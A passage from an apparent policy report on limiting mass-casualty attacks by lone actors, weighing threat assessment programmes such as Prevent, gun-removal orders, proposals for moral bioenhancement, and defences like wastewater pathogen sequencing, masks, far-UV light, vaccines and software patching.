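Even so, illness is a poor way to find attackers. Corner, Gill and Mason later found schizophrenia in 8.5% of 153 lone terrorists, compared with roughly 1% of the general population. Suppose a country of 60 million people has 60 future attackers. At these rates, about five of the attackers would have schizophrenia, as would about 600,000 people in the whole country. A programme that treated everyone with schizophrenia would treat about 120,000 people for each future attacker it reached, and would miss the other 55.

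A diagnosis is hardly more useful among people someone has already reported. ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals* reports that about 36% of people referred to Prevent have a mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, most commonly autism. That category is wider than Corner and Gill's, but the figures are similar, which suggests that a history of illness would not separate the attackers from the rest.

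The FBI studied 63 people who carried out mass or public shootings between 2000 and 2013. It could confirm a diagnosis of mental illness before the attack in only a quarter of them, including three people with a psychotic disorder. On average, each of the 63 had shown four or five kinds of behaviour that worried people around them. Behaviour is therefore a better reason than a diagnosis for starting an assessment. Illness matters more in deciding what to do next, because it is one of the few causes of violence that doctors can treat.

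Treatment can reduce ordinary violence considerably. Fazel and colleagues (2014) followed more than 80,000 Swedish patients who had been prescribed antipsychotics or mood stabilisers, and compared each patient's time on medication with their time off it. Convictions for violent crime were 45% lower while patients were taking antipsychotics. Fixed differences between patients, such as upbringing, cannot explain this result, but people may stop their medication when their lives are getting worse for other reasons.

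### How accurate the risk tools are

Assessors use checklists so that they don't rely on impressions. One of the best known, TRAP-18, has eight warning behaviours, such as research and preparation for an attack, *leakage* and a belief that there is no alternative to violence. It also has ten longer-term characteristics, including a personal grievance and rejection by an extremist group. Assessors use it to avoid overlooking anything important and to help decide how urgently to act, rather than simply adding up a score.

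Researchers have mostly tested these tools on past cases whose outcome was already known. Meloy and colleagues (2019), for example, compared 33 terrorist attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but had not attacked, and found that some of TRAP-18's indicators were more common among the attackers. This is encouraging, but more than half of the sample were attackers, and attackers are very rare in a real caseload. The people coding the cases may also find warning signs more easily when the file shows that the person went on to kill.

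Tools for predicting ordinary violence have a much longer record. Fazel and colleagues (2012) combined results for nearly 25,000 people in 73 samples. The tools for violent offending classed about 92% of those who went on to offend as higher risk, but also 64% of those who did not. Suppose a tool for mass attacks did equally well, and one referral in 1,000 would otherwise end in an attack. For every 1,000 people assessed, it would probably flag the one attacker and about 640 others, so the panel would have excluded only about a third of the people it started with.

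A stricter cut-off would flag fewer people but miss more attackers, the same trade-off as in mass surveillance. An assessment can still be useful because it doesn't have to end in a yes or no. A panel that learns a man is homeless, has stopped taking his medication and keeps a gun knows three things to change, even if it doesn't know whether he would ever have used the gun.

### Whether the programmes work

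No one has shown by experiment that a programme of this kind prevents terrorist attacks. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) found no studies strong enough to measure whether case management works, although many described how staff carry it out. Jugl and colleagues (2021) found only nine evaluations of programmes against extremism that were good enough to combine. The average effect was positive and moderately large, but the studies varied widely and relied heavily on measures of attitudes, which people can misreport and which may not lead to violence.

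Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) made one of the larger comparisons, among detained members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka. Over a year, detainees given a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme than those given a minimal version, but the government had not assigned them at random. The Tigers had also just lost their war, so giving up the cause may have been easier for them than for someone with a private hatred of humanity.

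The figures for Channel are hard to interpret. The Home Office reports that 949 of the 1,123 closed cases from 2024–25, or 85%, ended with no further radicalisation concerns. These include people taken on only to find out whether there was a problem, and they must also include people who refused support. Of the 1,472 people taken on, 616 are known to have refused. Only 523 cases fall outside the 949, because 174 ended in withdrawal and 349 were still open. Even if all 523 of those people had refused, at least 93 refusers would be among the 949. The true number is probably in the hundreds, since officials are supposed to close a case when the person refuses, which should leave few refusers among the open cases.

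The auditors found that a much lower share, 58%, left Channel in 2024–25 without further counter-terrorism concerns. They also found that repeat referrals had fallen from 34% to 21% over a decade. The fall could mean that the help is working, or that a surge in new referrals has brought in people with less serious problems.

The National Audit Office concluded in *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) that Prevent benefits the people it supports, but that it is "inherently difficult" to prove that it reduces terrorism. Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme, headed its statement *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026). The auditors did not go that far, though they did criticise the Home Office for evaluating Channel too little. The Home Office could have afforded to do more, because it left 28% of Prevent's £23.4 million budget for 2025–26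 unspent.

Better experiments exist for ordinary violence. In randomised trials in Chicago, Heller, Shah and colleagues (2017) offered teenage boys group sessions that taught them to slow down and question their first reaction to a conflict. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50% during the programme, but in the trial with longer follow-up the effect on crime did not last. These boys were mostly at risk of impulsive fights, so the sessions may not work on somebody who spends a year planning a massacre and may not be acting on impulse.

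A well-meant programme can also do harm. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an American experiment that began in the 1930s, counsellors befriended and helped about 250 boys for an average of five years. Thirty years later those boys had done worse than a matched group who received nothing, with more repeat offending and more serious mental illness. That risk matters a great deal for a programme in which nearly everyone was harmless before treatment.

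### Taking guns away

More than twenty American states let a court temporarily remove guns from a person who seems dangerous, even if that person has committed no crime. Police, and in many states relatives, can ask for the order. A judge can usually grant a short order at once but must hold a hearing before extending it, often for a year. Unlike Channel, the order does not need the person's consent, and it can work even if the person still wants to do harm.

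Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 cases in California in which a judge had issued such an order after someone threatened a mass shooting or seemed to be preparing one. Police recovered 52 guns. As of August 2019, the researchers had found no sign that any of the threatened shootings had happened, but they stressed that nobody could know what would have happened without the orders. If each person had a one in ten chance of going ahead without an order, there was still an 11% chance that none of the 21 would have done so. If each had a one in a hundred chance, that figure rises to 81%. The absence of shootings is therefore only modest evidence that the orders prevented one.

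Courts use the orders for such threats fairly often. Zeoli and colleagues (2022) examined 6,787 cases in six states and found that 662, about 10%, followed a threat to kill at least three people. Schools were the most common target.

The evidence on suicide is stronger because suicides are common enough for researchers to estimate an effect. Swanson and colleagues (2017) estimated that Connecticut prevented one suicide for every ten to twenty people whose guns the police removed. An order issued to prevent a massacre may instead prevent the gun owner's suicide.

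The orders depend on a gun being a distinct object that police can find and take, and on many would-be attackers having no easy substitute. If the weapon were a computer file and a few common chemicals, an officer would not know what to remove, and the person could replace them within a day.

### Two thousand people for one attack

Suppose that one referral in 1,000 would end in an attack and that treatment halves the chance. Treating 1,000 people then prevents half an attack on average, so a programme has to treat 2,000 people for each attack averted. In general, the number is

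people treated per attack averted = 1/(chance of an attack × share prevented by treatment)

If the chance is one in 10,000, the programme has to treat 20,000 people. For Prevent, the chance is probably below one in 1,000, because a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about ten future attackers among the latest year's referrals alone, and Britain has had far fewer attacks than that in a typical year.

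Treating 2,000 people to avert one attack can still be worthwhile. If Prevent spent about £17 million last year and Channel took on some 1,850 people, the cost was very roughly £9,000 each, not counting what local authorities spent. At £10,000 each, averting one attack would cost £20 million. British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so by their standard the programme would be worth the money if the average attack killed ten people, even counting only the lives saved. Most attacks kill fewer, but an attack with an engineered virus could kill a million, and averting it would then cost £20 per life saved.

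Many of the other 1,999 people are children with real problems, and a good programme leaves them better off. Someone wrongly identified as a threat suffers much less from being given a mentor or a flat than from being arrested. He may still resent being treated as a potential terrorist, and if whole communities share that resentment, fewer relatives will report concerns. Referrals from friends and family fell by 7% in the year to March 2025, and those from the wider community fell by 25%, while total referrals rose by 27%. People worried about a friend may have gone to a school or the police instead, but the auditors found that the Home Office knows little about what keeps people from making referrals.

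A treatment that halves the risk of attack among those treated prevents fewer than half of all attacks, because it does not reach every attacker. Suppose 10,000 people are referred, ten of whom are future attackers. If Channel takes on 18% of them and 55% of those consent, it treats 990 people. If the panels choose no better than chance, those 990 include about one attacker, and treatment prevents about 5% of the attacks. If the panels find all ten and the attackers consent as often as everyone else, treatment reaches five or six of them and prevents about 27%. Both percentages would be lower if there were also attackers whom nobody referred.

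Better assessment and persuasion could turn more people away from violence, but not everyone. Some people will always hide their intentions or refuse help, and some will accept it without changing. Others will start to want mass harm after their last assessment. A state could override refusals by detaining everyone a panel was worried about, but nearly all of the people detained would be harmless.

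### Whether the residual can shrink

This fits Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives. If a single person could end civilisation, reducing the number who wanted to would not help unless it fell to zero, which he thought might be "completely infeasible". Unless human nature were re-engineered worldwide, he thought such efforts could usefully supplement other measures but would give only very partial protection.

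Ćirković replied to Bostrom's paper in the same journal, *Global Policy*, with *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objected that Bostrom had treated the apocalyptic residual as a fixed quantity and paid little attention to who is in it. He argued that its members change all the time, so researchers should ask what experiences and traits bring a person into it. He did not expect deradicalisation to empty the residual, but thought it would help to gain time. He also suggested that many attacks would need some minimum number of people working together, in which case removing a few of them could be enough to prevent the attack.

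Ćirković's own answer was that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of the residual. He named this after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses all faith in humanity and invites aliens to invade. He feared a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to stop attackers, the surveillance radicalises people living under it, and governments respond with more.

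A novel can suggest a hypothesis but isn't evidence for it. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, the Columbine killers and the Palm Springs bomber all lived in democracies. These are only a few cases, and people under totalitarian rule have had less chance to attempt anything similar, but they show that people can attempt mass harm without having lived under totalitarianism. The feedback he described, in which surveillance drives more people to attempt attacks, is more plausible when surveillance is weak. If surveillance stops half of all attempts, a doubling in the number of people who try would cancel its benefit. If it stops 99%, the number would have to rise a hundredfold.

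His call for research is much easier to accept than his theory. Threat assessment teams already hold thousands of files on people who talked about mass killing, most of whom never tried it. Comparing them over many years with the few who did would show more than studying attackers alone, provided the researchers could protect people's privacy. The comparison might show that some experiences matter more than others and are easier to prevent. Bostrom's argument would still apply to any weapon that needs only one user, but nobody knows how small the residual could become, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

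### Helping people at the three stages

At the specialist stage, a programme can give each of 500 people far more attention than Prevent can give its referrals. Their colleagues may notice a crisis early, and employers can make treatment a condition of continued access. American programmes for doctors with drug or alcohol problems use similar pressure, requiring them to accept treatment and years of testing to keep their licences. McLellan and colleagues (2008) followed about 800 of these doctors and found that nearly four in five were licensed and working after five years. The study concerned addiction rather than violence and had no control group, but it suggests that people with a valued career will accept close supervision. As with vetting, though, a scientist who fears losing access may hide an illness.

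Tens of thousands of people at the practitioner stage still have employers and professional bodies that could run such schemes. Assessors can also prioritise the few referrals of people with the relevant skills. If treatment prevented a quarter of attacks, close to the best case in the example above, the ten-year risk in Sotos's model would fall from 4.9% to 3.7%.

By the public stage, a programme can no longer dismiss a threatening person for lacking the means to carry out an attack. Its caseload need not grow, because the spread of the means does not by itself make more people want to kill. This is an advantage over vetting or licensing. But each person the programme fails to reach is far more dangerous. A programme that prevented a quarter of attacks would lower the ten-year risk of a civilisation-ending attack only from 99.3% to about 98%. It would still prevent about a quarter of the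 deaths from attacks that civilisation can survive.

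## Proposals to change moral dispositions across a population

Threat assessment can help only people whom somebody has noticed. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed to reach everyone else by improving the moral dispositions of the whole population. They argued for this in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement and in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). *Moral enhancement* means making people more strongly disposed to act well, which parents and schools already attempt. *Moral bioenhancement* would do this with drugs, genetic changes or devices that act on the brain.

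### From easy harm to compulsory treatment

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent. Their example is a student at Virginia Tech who shot 32 people dead within minutes in 2007. They wrote that hardly anyone could ever save 32 lives so quickly. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called this absurd. He pointed out that a passenger who jumped on a man trying to bomb an airliner at Christmas 2009 may have saved all 290 people on board, and that vaccination ended smallpox.

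Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that chances to save many people are rare. Any driver could plough into a crowd on any day, but most people never get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took ten years and a campaign in every country, whereas spreading it deliberately would be far quicker. They seem right, but the argument for moral enhancement needs only the narrower claim that a single attack could do irreversible harm.

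The next premise is that technology is bringing such harm within reach of small groups. Persson and Savulescu define *ultimate harm* as making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They expected "perhaps millions" of people to gain the power to cause it this century, and thought that some of so many people were bound to want to use that power. Bostrom later made much the same point about his "apocalyptic residual".

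They then argued that human morality is too narrow for this situation. According to Savulescu and Persson's *Unfit for the future* (2012), an article drawn from the book, it evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people with simple tools. People therefore care most about the near future and those close to them, distrust strangers, and feel little responsibility for harm they cause together with millions of others. Persson and Savulescu concluded that research on biomedical methods is urgent because moral education has had only modest success in more than two thousand years. In 2008 they had argued that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to take it. They admitted that such a treatment might not arrive in time, or at all.

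Harris replied that mass death could also come from incompetence, which better motives would not prevent, and that waiting for moral enhancement would hold back life-saving science. Persson and Savulescu answered that they had called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient, and that they wanted science to continue because research would have to produce the means of moral enhancement.

A more serious difficulty is that narrow sympathies don't explain why some people become attackers, since nearly everyone has them and hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. They may explain why voters will not pay to limit climate change or to stockpile vaccines for other countries. Making the public more generous might therefore increase spending on defences without reducing the number of attackers.

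### What they say about privacy

The book also argues that people should be ready to give up their privacy to stop terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction. In *Book review*, Sotala (2012) complained that the book dismisses any moral right to privacy in four pages and considers only two defences of that right: that spying violates property rights, and that it makes people uncomfortable.

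Persson and Savulescu later clarified their position in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*. They deny that people have a moral right to stop others from learning true things about them, but accept that a state may create legal rights to privacy for the common good. They argue that following a stranger down the street for a minute wrongs nobody, but that a law against doing it for weeks is justified because anyone who takes that much trouble probably means harm.

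On this view, whether mass surveillance is justified depends entirely on its consequences, including the dangers of state power described earlier. Sotala pointed out one consequence that follows from the book's own premises. If people fear harm more than they value an equal benefit, they will treat anyone who looks slightly dangerous harshly, even someone who would never hurt anybody. Hauskeller (2012) allowed that Persson and Savulescu might be right to want less individual liberty, but found this hard to accept.

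### What drugs and lessons have achieved

According to *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, proponents rely on a small number of studies of drugs such as oxytocin, propranolol and those that act on serotonin. Some of the best-known results have not held up.

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave it to volunteers as a nasal spray before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Thirteen of the 29 people given oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with six of the 29 given a placebo. Declerck and colleagues (2020), including one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect on trust. De Dreu and colleagues (2011) reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders. If that is right, the hormone could worsen the narrow moral concern that Persson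 and Savulescu wanted to cure.

Citalopram, a common antidepressant, increases the activity of serotonin in the brain. Crockett and colleagues (2015) gave people a single dose of it or a placebo and asked how much money they would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. People on the drug gave up about 73 pence per shock to spare a stranger, compared with 44 pence for people on the placebo. They also gave up more to spare themselves, 60 pence compared with 35, so the drug may simply have made shocks seem worse.

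Millions of people already take such drugs, so their effects can be studied outside the laboratory. Molero and colleagues (2015) followed about 850,000 Swedes who had been prescribed antidepressants of this type. Among those aged 15 to 24, convictions for violent crime were 43% more frequent while they were taking the drugs than while they were not. The study found no clear difference at older ages. Young people may start treatment when their lives are going badly, so the drugs did not necessarily cause the crimes. But the study provides no evidence that a population taking them becomes more peaceful.

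Calling any of this moral improvement is also questionable. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow objects that alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could count as moral enhancers by the same standard.

The evidence for education is better, though mixed. Durlak and colleagues (2011) combined studies of 213 school programmes that taught social and emotional skills to about 270,000 pupils. Helpful behaviour improved by 0.24 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ, and about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) A US government evaluation published in 2010 tested seven such programmes in 84 schools and found no improvement on average.

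None of these studies measured anything close to a wish for mass killing, and it is hard to see how one could. If one person in a million has that wish, a trial with a million participants would include only about one such person.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement could remove virtue by removing the freedom to do wrong, since "there is no virtue in doing what you must."

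Persson and Savulescu replied that moral enhancement would leave people free whichever theory of freedom is true. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine what they do, an enhanced person is as free as somebody who is naturally kind. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no treatment can be fully effective, and enhanced people can still do wrong. But on the second theory, enhancement could not be relied on to prevent ultimate harm, which was its original purpose, because one person who still chose to cause it would be enough.

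They also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only decisions to commit atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that people would keep extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom they lost. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, likewise finds that Harris and those who agree with him have trouble explaining why the freedom to do wrong should outweigh the value of good behavior.

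This reply seems right for mass murder. Few people would say that police who stop a massacre wrong the killer by limiting his choices. But a real treatment, unlike the God Machine, would alter the feelings of roughly a million people for each one who might otherwise attempt mass harm, so the freedom at stake mostly belongs to people who would never have attempted it.

Some treatments would threaten freedom less than others. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, distinguishes implanting a powerful new desire from reducing a person's temptation to act against their own sincere judgement. Persson and Savulescu mostly hoped for the milder kind, which would help people who know what is right but fail to do it. A person who believes that killing everyone is right does not have that problem. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, similarly distinguishes making people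 more moral from making them more motivated to be moral, and extra motivation could make someone with that belief more dangerous.

Altruism and a sense of justice, the two dispositions that Persson and Savulescu most wanted to strengthen, can themselves motivate mass harm. Extreme negative utilitarians would end human life out of concern for suffering, and people with a private grudge often feel they are avenging an injustice. Persson and Savulescu would say that a sound sense of justice keeps anger in proportion and away from people who don't deserve it. If so, a treatment would have to improve judgement as well as feeling, and no known drug does that.

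### People who refuse, and treatment in secret

The philosopher Vojin Rakić proposed making moral bioenhancement voluntary. He argued that compulsion would destroy something so central to human life that doing so would itself be a form of ultimate harm. But would-be attackers can decline a voluntary programme, which is why Persson and Savulescu originally favoured compulsion. According to Gibson's *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020), the two have since moved away from insisting on it.

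Gibson suggested a compromise based on herd immunity. When enough people are immune to a disease, it stops spreading, which also protects those who are not immune. If immoral behaviour spreads from person to person in a similar way, treating enough volunteers might restrain the people who refuse. If each patient would infect R others without any immunity in the population, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is two and two thirds when R is three.

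This might slow the spread of a violent ideology or reduce imitation of earlier attacks, but it would do little to stop someone who arrives at the idea alone. Herd immunity also fails where unprotected people live close together, as when measles breaks out in communities that avoid vaccines. Members of a group like Aum Shinrikyo would presumably all refuse treatment. Gibson's case also depends on there being an effective treatment and on everyone agreeing about what counts as moral improvement.

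Parker Crutchfield argued in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019) that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and that by the standards of public health ethics a secret programme would be better than an open one. He thought secrecy would do more for liberty, equality, autonomy and overall welfare. For example, an open programme would have to punish or restrain people who refused the drug, while a secret one would not, because people would not know they were taking it.

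His conclusion is conditional, so anyone who finds secret drugging unacceptable can take it as a reason to reject compulsion. Persson and Savulescu's precedents, education and fluoridation, are both public. Parents know what schools teach, and voters can have fluoride taken out of the water. People could not challenge a secret programme in court or vote against it, and their doctors could not trace a side effect to a drug missing from their records.

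In another context, Crutchfield argues in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* that new ways of influencing the mind are not relevantly different from ordinary intrusions on it, and that strong protection against the new ones might also forbid the ordinary ones. But a person can usually notice and answer an advertisement or an argument, which is impossible with a secret drug.

Secrecy would probably not last either. Thousands of people would have to make, deliver and monitor the drug, and a single contractor was enough to reveal the NSA's telephone programme. Once the drugging was revealed, many people would distrust vaccines and tap water, and groups that already believed the government was poisoning them would have proof.

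### Would a better average mean fewer extremes?

Even if a treatment worked and everyone took it, its effect on the number of would-be mass killers would depend on how a change in the average moral disposition affects the extremes.

If willingness to cause mass harm follows a normal distribution, and only people more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average would act on it, then one person in a million would act. As the treatment shifts the whole distribution lower, the number of people above that threshold falls very quickly.

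| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | People beyond the line, per million | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 0.24 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

The best argument for trying to change everybody is that a shift of 0.24 standard deviations, the average effect in Durlak's school studies, would be barely noticeable in daily life but would reduce the number of people at the extreme by 70%.

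The 70% reduction depends on the untested assumption that the bell curve still holds at the one-in-a-million extreme and that people there respond to the treatment like everyone else. A similar assumption would fail for height. Better nutrition has made the average person taller, but it has not changed how many babies are born with achondroplasia, a genetic condition that causes very short stature. The desire to commit mass killing may likewise have a separate cause, such as a delusion or an unusual ideology. If the treatment had no effect on nine in ten would-be mass killers, the reduction would be only 7%.

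The whole gain from a shift of 0.24 would disappear if people's responses to the treatment varied enough to increase the standard deviation by 5%. But the assumption could be too pessimistic, since a kinder population might humiliate fewer people and so create fewer grudges.

### Changing everyone at the three stages

When only 500 experts have the means to cause mass harm, reaching them by treating a population of 300 million would mean treating 600,000 people for each expert. If an effective treatment existed, an employer could instead make it a condition of access, as with vetting. Even if moral dispositions followed a bell curve and treatment shifted the average by 0.24, the ten-year risk in Sotos's model would fall only from 0.05% to 0.015%.

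By the practitioner stage, the same shift would cut the risk from 4.9% to 1.5%, a larger reduction than treating identified individuals would achieve in the best case. But a programme that began with today's five-year-olds would take about forty years to reach half of all adults. If the number of capable actors grew by 10% a year, it would rise more than fortyfold in that time, and a 70% reduction in risk would offset only about twelve years of that growth. Keeping the risk steady as the number of capable actors rose from 500 to 50,000 would take a shift of about 0.86 standard deviations, far more than any drug or lesson has produced. The average person would then be better disposed than 80% of people are today.

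At the public stage, a shift of 0.24 would lower the ten-year risk of a civilisation-ending attack from 99.3% to 77%, for the same reason that halving the number of attackers achieves little there. To hold the risk at its specialist-stage level, the average person would have to become better disposed than about 95% of people today. For attacks that civilisation can survive, the 0.24 shift would prevent 70% of the deaths without anyone having to identify the attackers. That figure again assumes that dispositions follow the bell curve, and that the programme is worldwide. A country of 300 million that treated its whole population would reach less than 4% of the people who might release a virus.

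## Defences that limit the damage of an attack

An air filter removes a virus equally well whether a terrorist released it, a hobbyist let it out by accident, or it came from a bat. Defences of this kind work without identifying suspects, so they avoid the risk of treating a harmless person as an attacker. In the formula for expected deaths given earlier, they lower the deaths per attack.

The cost of these defences depends more on how many kinds of attack are possible than on how many people could attack. A vaccine protects people from a virus whether one person could release it or a million could. The number of attackers still matters indirectly, because more attackers will try more methods. A well-informed attacker will also choose a method that the defences don't cover.

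### Finding an outbreak in sewage

Many viruses pass into the faeces of the people they infect, so laboratories can detect an outbreak by testing sewage, sometimes before anyone has seen a doctor. Most programmes look for a fixed list of viruses, which is cheap. Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige* reports that about fifteen treatment plants cover 43% of Sweden's population, and that national monitoring should cost the state less than half a krona (about five US cents) per resident a year.

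Tests for a fixed list of known viruses might miss an engineered one. *Metagenomic sequencing* avoids this problem by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, which software then searches for viruses, including unfamiliar ones. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes an American network called CASPER that has used this method at 27 sites serving 13 million people.

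The cost rises steeply if a virus must be found while it is still rare. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) estimated the cost from three American studies that had handled sewage in different ways. Detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 before it had infected 1% of the local population would cost one site $144,000 a year with the best method and $11.8 million with the worst. Detecting it before it had infected 0.01% would cost from about $2 million to over $1 billion a year.

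Laboratories can reduce this cost by using chemical probes to pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that using probes would cost $69,100 to $287,000 per site per year for the 0.01% target. A hundred sites would cost at most $29 million a year, compared with about $200 million with the best method that doesn't use probes. But probes may bring back part of the original problem by making the test less sensitive to a virus that nobody expected.

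Results also have to arrive quickly. SecureBio Detection (2026), a non-profit group that works with CASPER, reported in March that the network's fastest warning so far had come seven days after the sample was collected. The group hopes to cut this to five days, or to three with heavy investment. The network also found measles in sewage from more than a million people when there was only one known case among them. That result shows the method at its best, but the group does not yet know how many measles cases the network has missed.

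Suppose 1,000 people are infected on the day a laboratory collects the first sample containing enough virus to detect. The table shows how many will be infected by the time the warning arrives.

| Infections double every | Warning after 7 days | After 5 days | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 11,300 | 5,700 | 2,800 |
| 3 days | 5,000 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| 7 days | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,300 |

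If infections double every three days and the response stops the spread at once, shortening the delay from seven days to three prevents 3,000 of 5,000 infections. More sensitive tests can save more time than faster ones, because at that rate a virus takes about 20 days to go from infecting 0.01% of a city to 1%.

Sewage monitoring helps most when a virus spreads for weeks before it makes people seriously ill. If a virus quickly put people in intensive care, doctors might notice it first. Monitoring at airports could also catch a virus arriving from a country that doesn't test its sewage. O’Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, reports that air samplers detected influenza A in 17% of samples, and that these results rose and fell with national influenza figures. The samplers detected the COVID-19 virus in 98% of samples,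 but those results didn't follow national COVID-19 figures.

Governments find it hard to keep paying for a warning system between emergencies. The United States spent more than $500 million on sewage monitoring from 2021 to 2024, or roughly 37 cents per resident a year. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimated that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. At a cost of 37 cents a year, it would be worth having even if such a pandemic came only once in 4,000 years. They wrote the paper because the funding was due to run out in September 2025.

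### Masks and cleaner air

Masks are the quickest way for people to act on a warning. An N95 mask must stop at least 95% of test particles in the laboratory, and American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one reduces the particles its wearer breathes in by 90%. The protection is the same whichever virus the particles contain.

Masks do much less for a whole population, because many people don't wear them or wear them badly. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of mask promotion in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about 9%. The villagers had cloth or surgical masks, which leak more than N95s, and most people still didn't wear them properly.

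Masks protect people immediately if they already have them. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought the country would need in a year-long pandemic, and factories took months to catch up. Reusable rubber respirators last for years and need only new filters. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Those workers could then keep power stations and food supplies running while everyone else stayed at home.

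Cleaner air protects people without their having to do anything. Dal Porto and colleagues (2022) tested a home-made purifier built from a household fan and four or five filters for about $75. It delivered at least 1,000 cubic metres of clean air an hour, five times the volume of a 200-cubic-metre classroom. If the classroom's ventilation already replaced the air twice an hour, adding the purifier would cut the amount of virus in the air by about 70%.

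*Far-ultraviolet light*, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivates viruses and bacteria in the air but hardly penetrates living skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them still need ventilation.

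Removing germs from the air in one room may prevent few infections if people are also exposed elsewhere. During a 1941 measles epidemic in Philadelphia, about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with an older type of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in classrooms without one. Later school trials found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also met on buses and at home. In a trial in Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found about 9% fewer respiratory infections while ultraviolet lamps were in use, a difference that chance could explain. No trial has tested cleaning the air in most of a city's buildings.

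Filters and lamps work within minutes once they are running, but installing them in a country's schools, offices and trains would take years, so most of that work has to be done before an attack.

### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines protect people wherever they go, but developers usually have to know the virus first. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine only 326 days later. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Several governments have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus.

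Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late if nothing else slowed the spread. If infections kept doubling every three days, a virus would go from one person to everyone on Earth in about 100 days. If instead a warning came at 5,000 infections, and masks, cleaner air and staying at home stretched the doubling time to 30 days, there would be about 50,000 infections after 100 days and more than nine million after 326 days. Vaccination would still take months after that, so the faster vaccine is useful mainly when combined with measures that slow the spread.

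A drug can help people who are already infected. Hammond and colleagues (2022) found that Paxlovid, an antiviral, cut hospital admissions and deaths from COVID-19 by 89% among unvaccinated people at high risk who started it within three days of their first symptoms. American regulators authorised it in December 2021, nearly two years after the virus appeared. A government can stockpile drugs, but it has to guess which ones will work. The United States had stockpiled tecovirimat against smallpox, but when researchers tested it in Congo against mpox, a related disease, patients' sores healed no faster than with a placebo.

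### Repairing software before attackers use the flaw

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find, as the early-access programmes described earlier showed, and a company can send a fix to millions of computers at once. Once defenders repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. But programmers keep introducing new flaws as they write new code.

Installing the fixes is much slower than finding the flaws. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after fixes were released to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still unrepaired after a year. Ament and colleagues showed that attackers can now use AI models to turn a published fix into a working attack before the fix reaches users.

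The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed how much damage a delay in installing a fix can allow. Microsoft had released one 59 days earlier, but the malicious program still spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but the attack relied on a flaw that was already public, so a small group could have done much the same.

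Automatic updates shorten the delay in fixing phones and browsers. Hospitals and power companies have more trouble updating their equipment, because it may be decades old and a faulty update could stop a machine that people's lives depend on. They can limit the damage in other ways, such as keeping critical equipment off the internet and practising how to run it by hand.

### Reasons to doubt that defence can keep up

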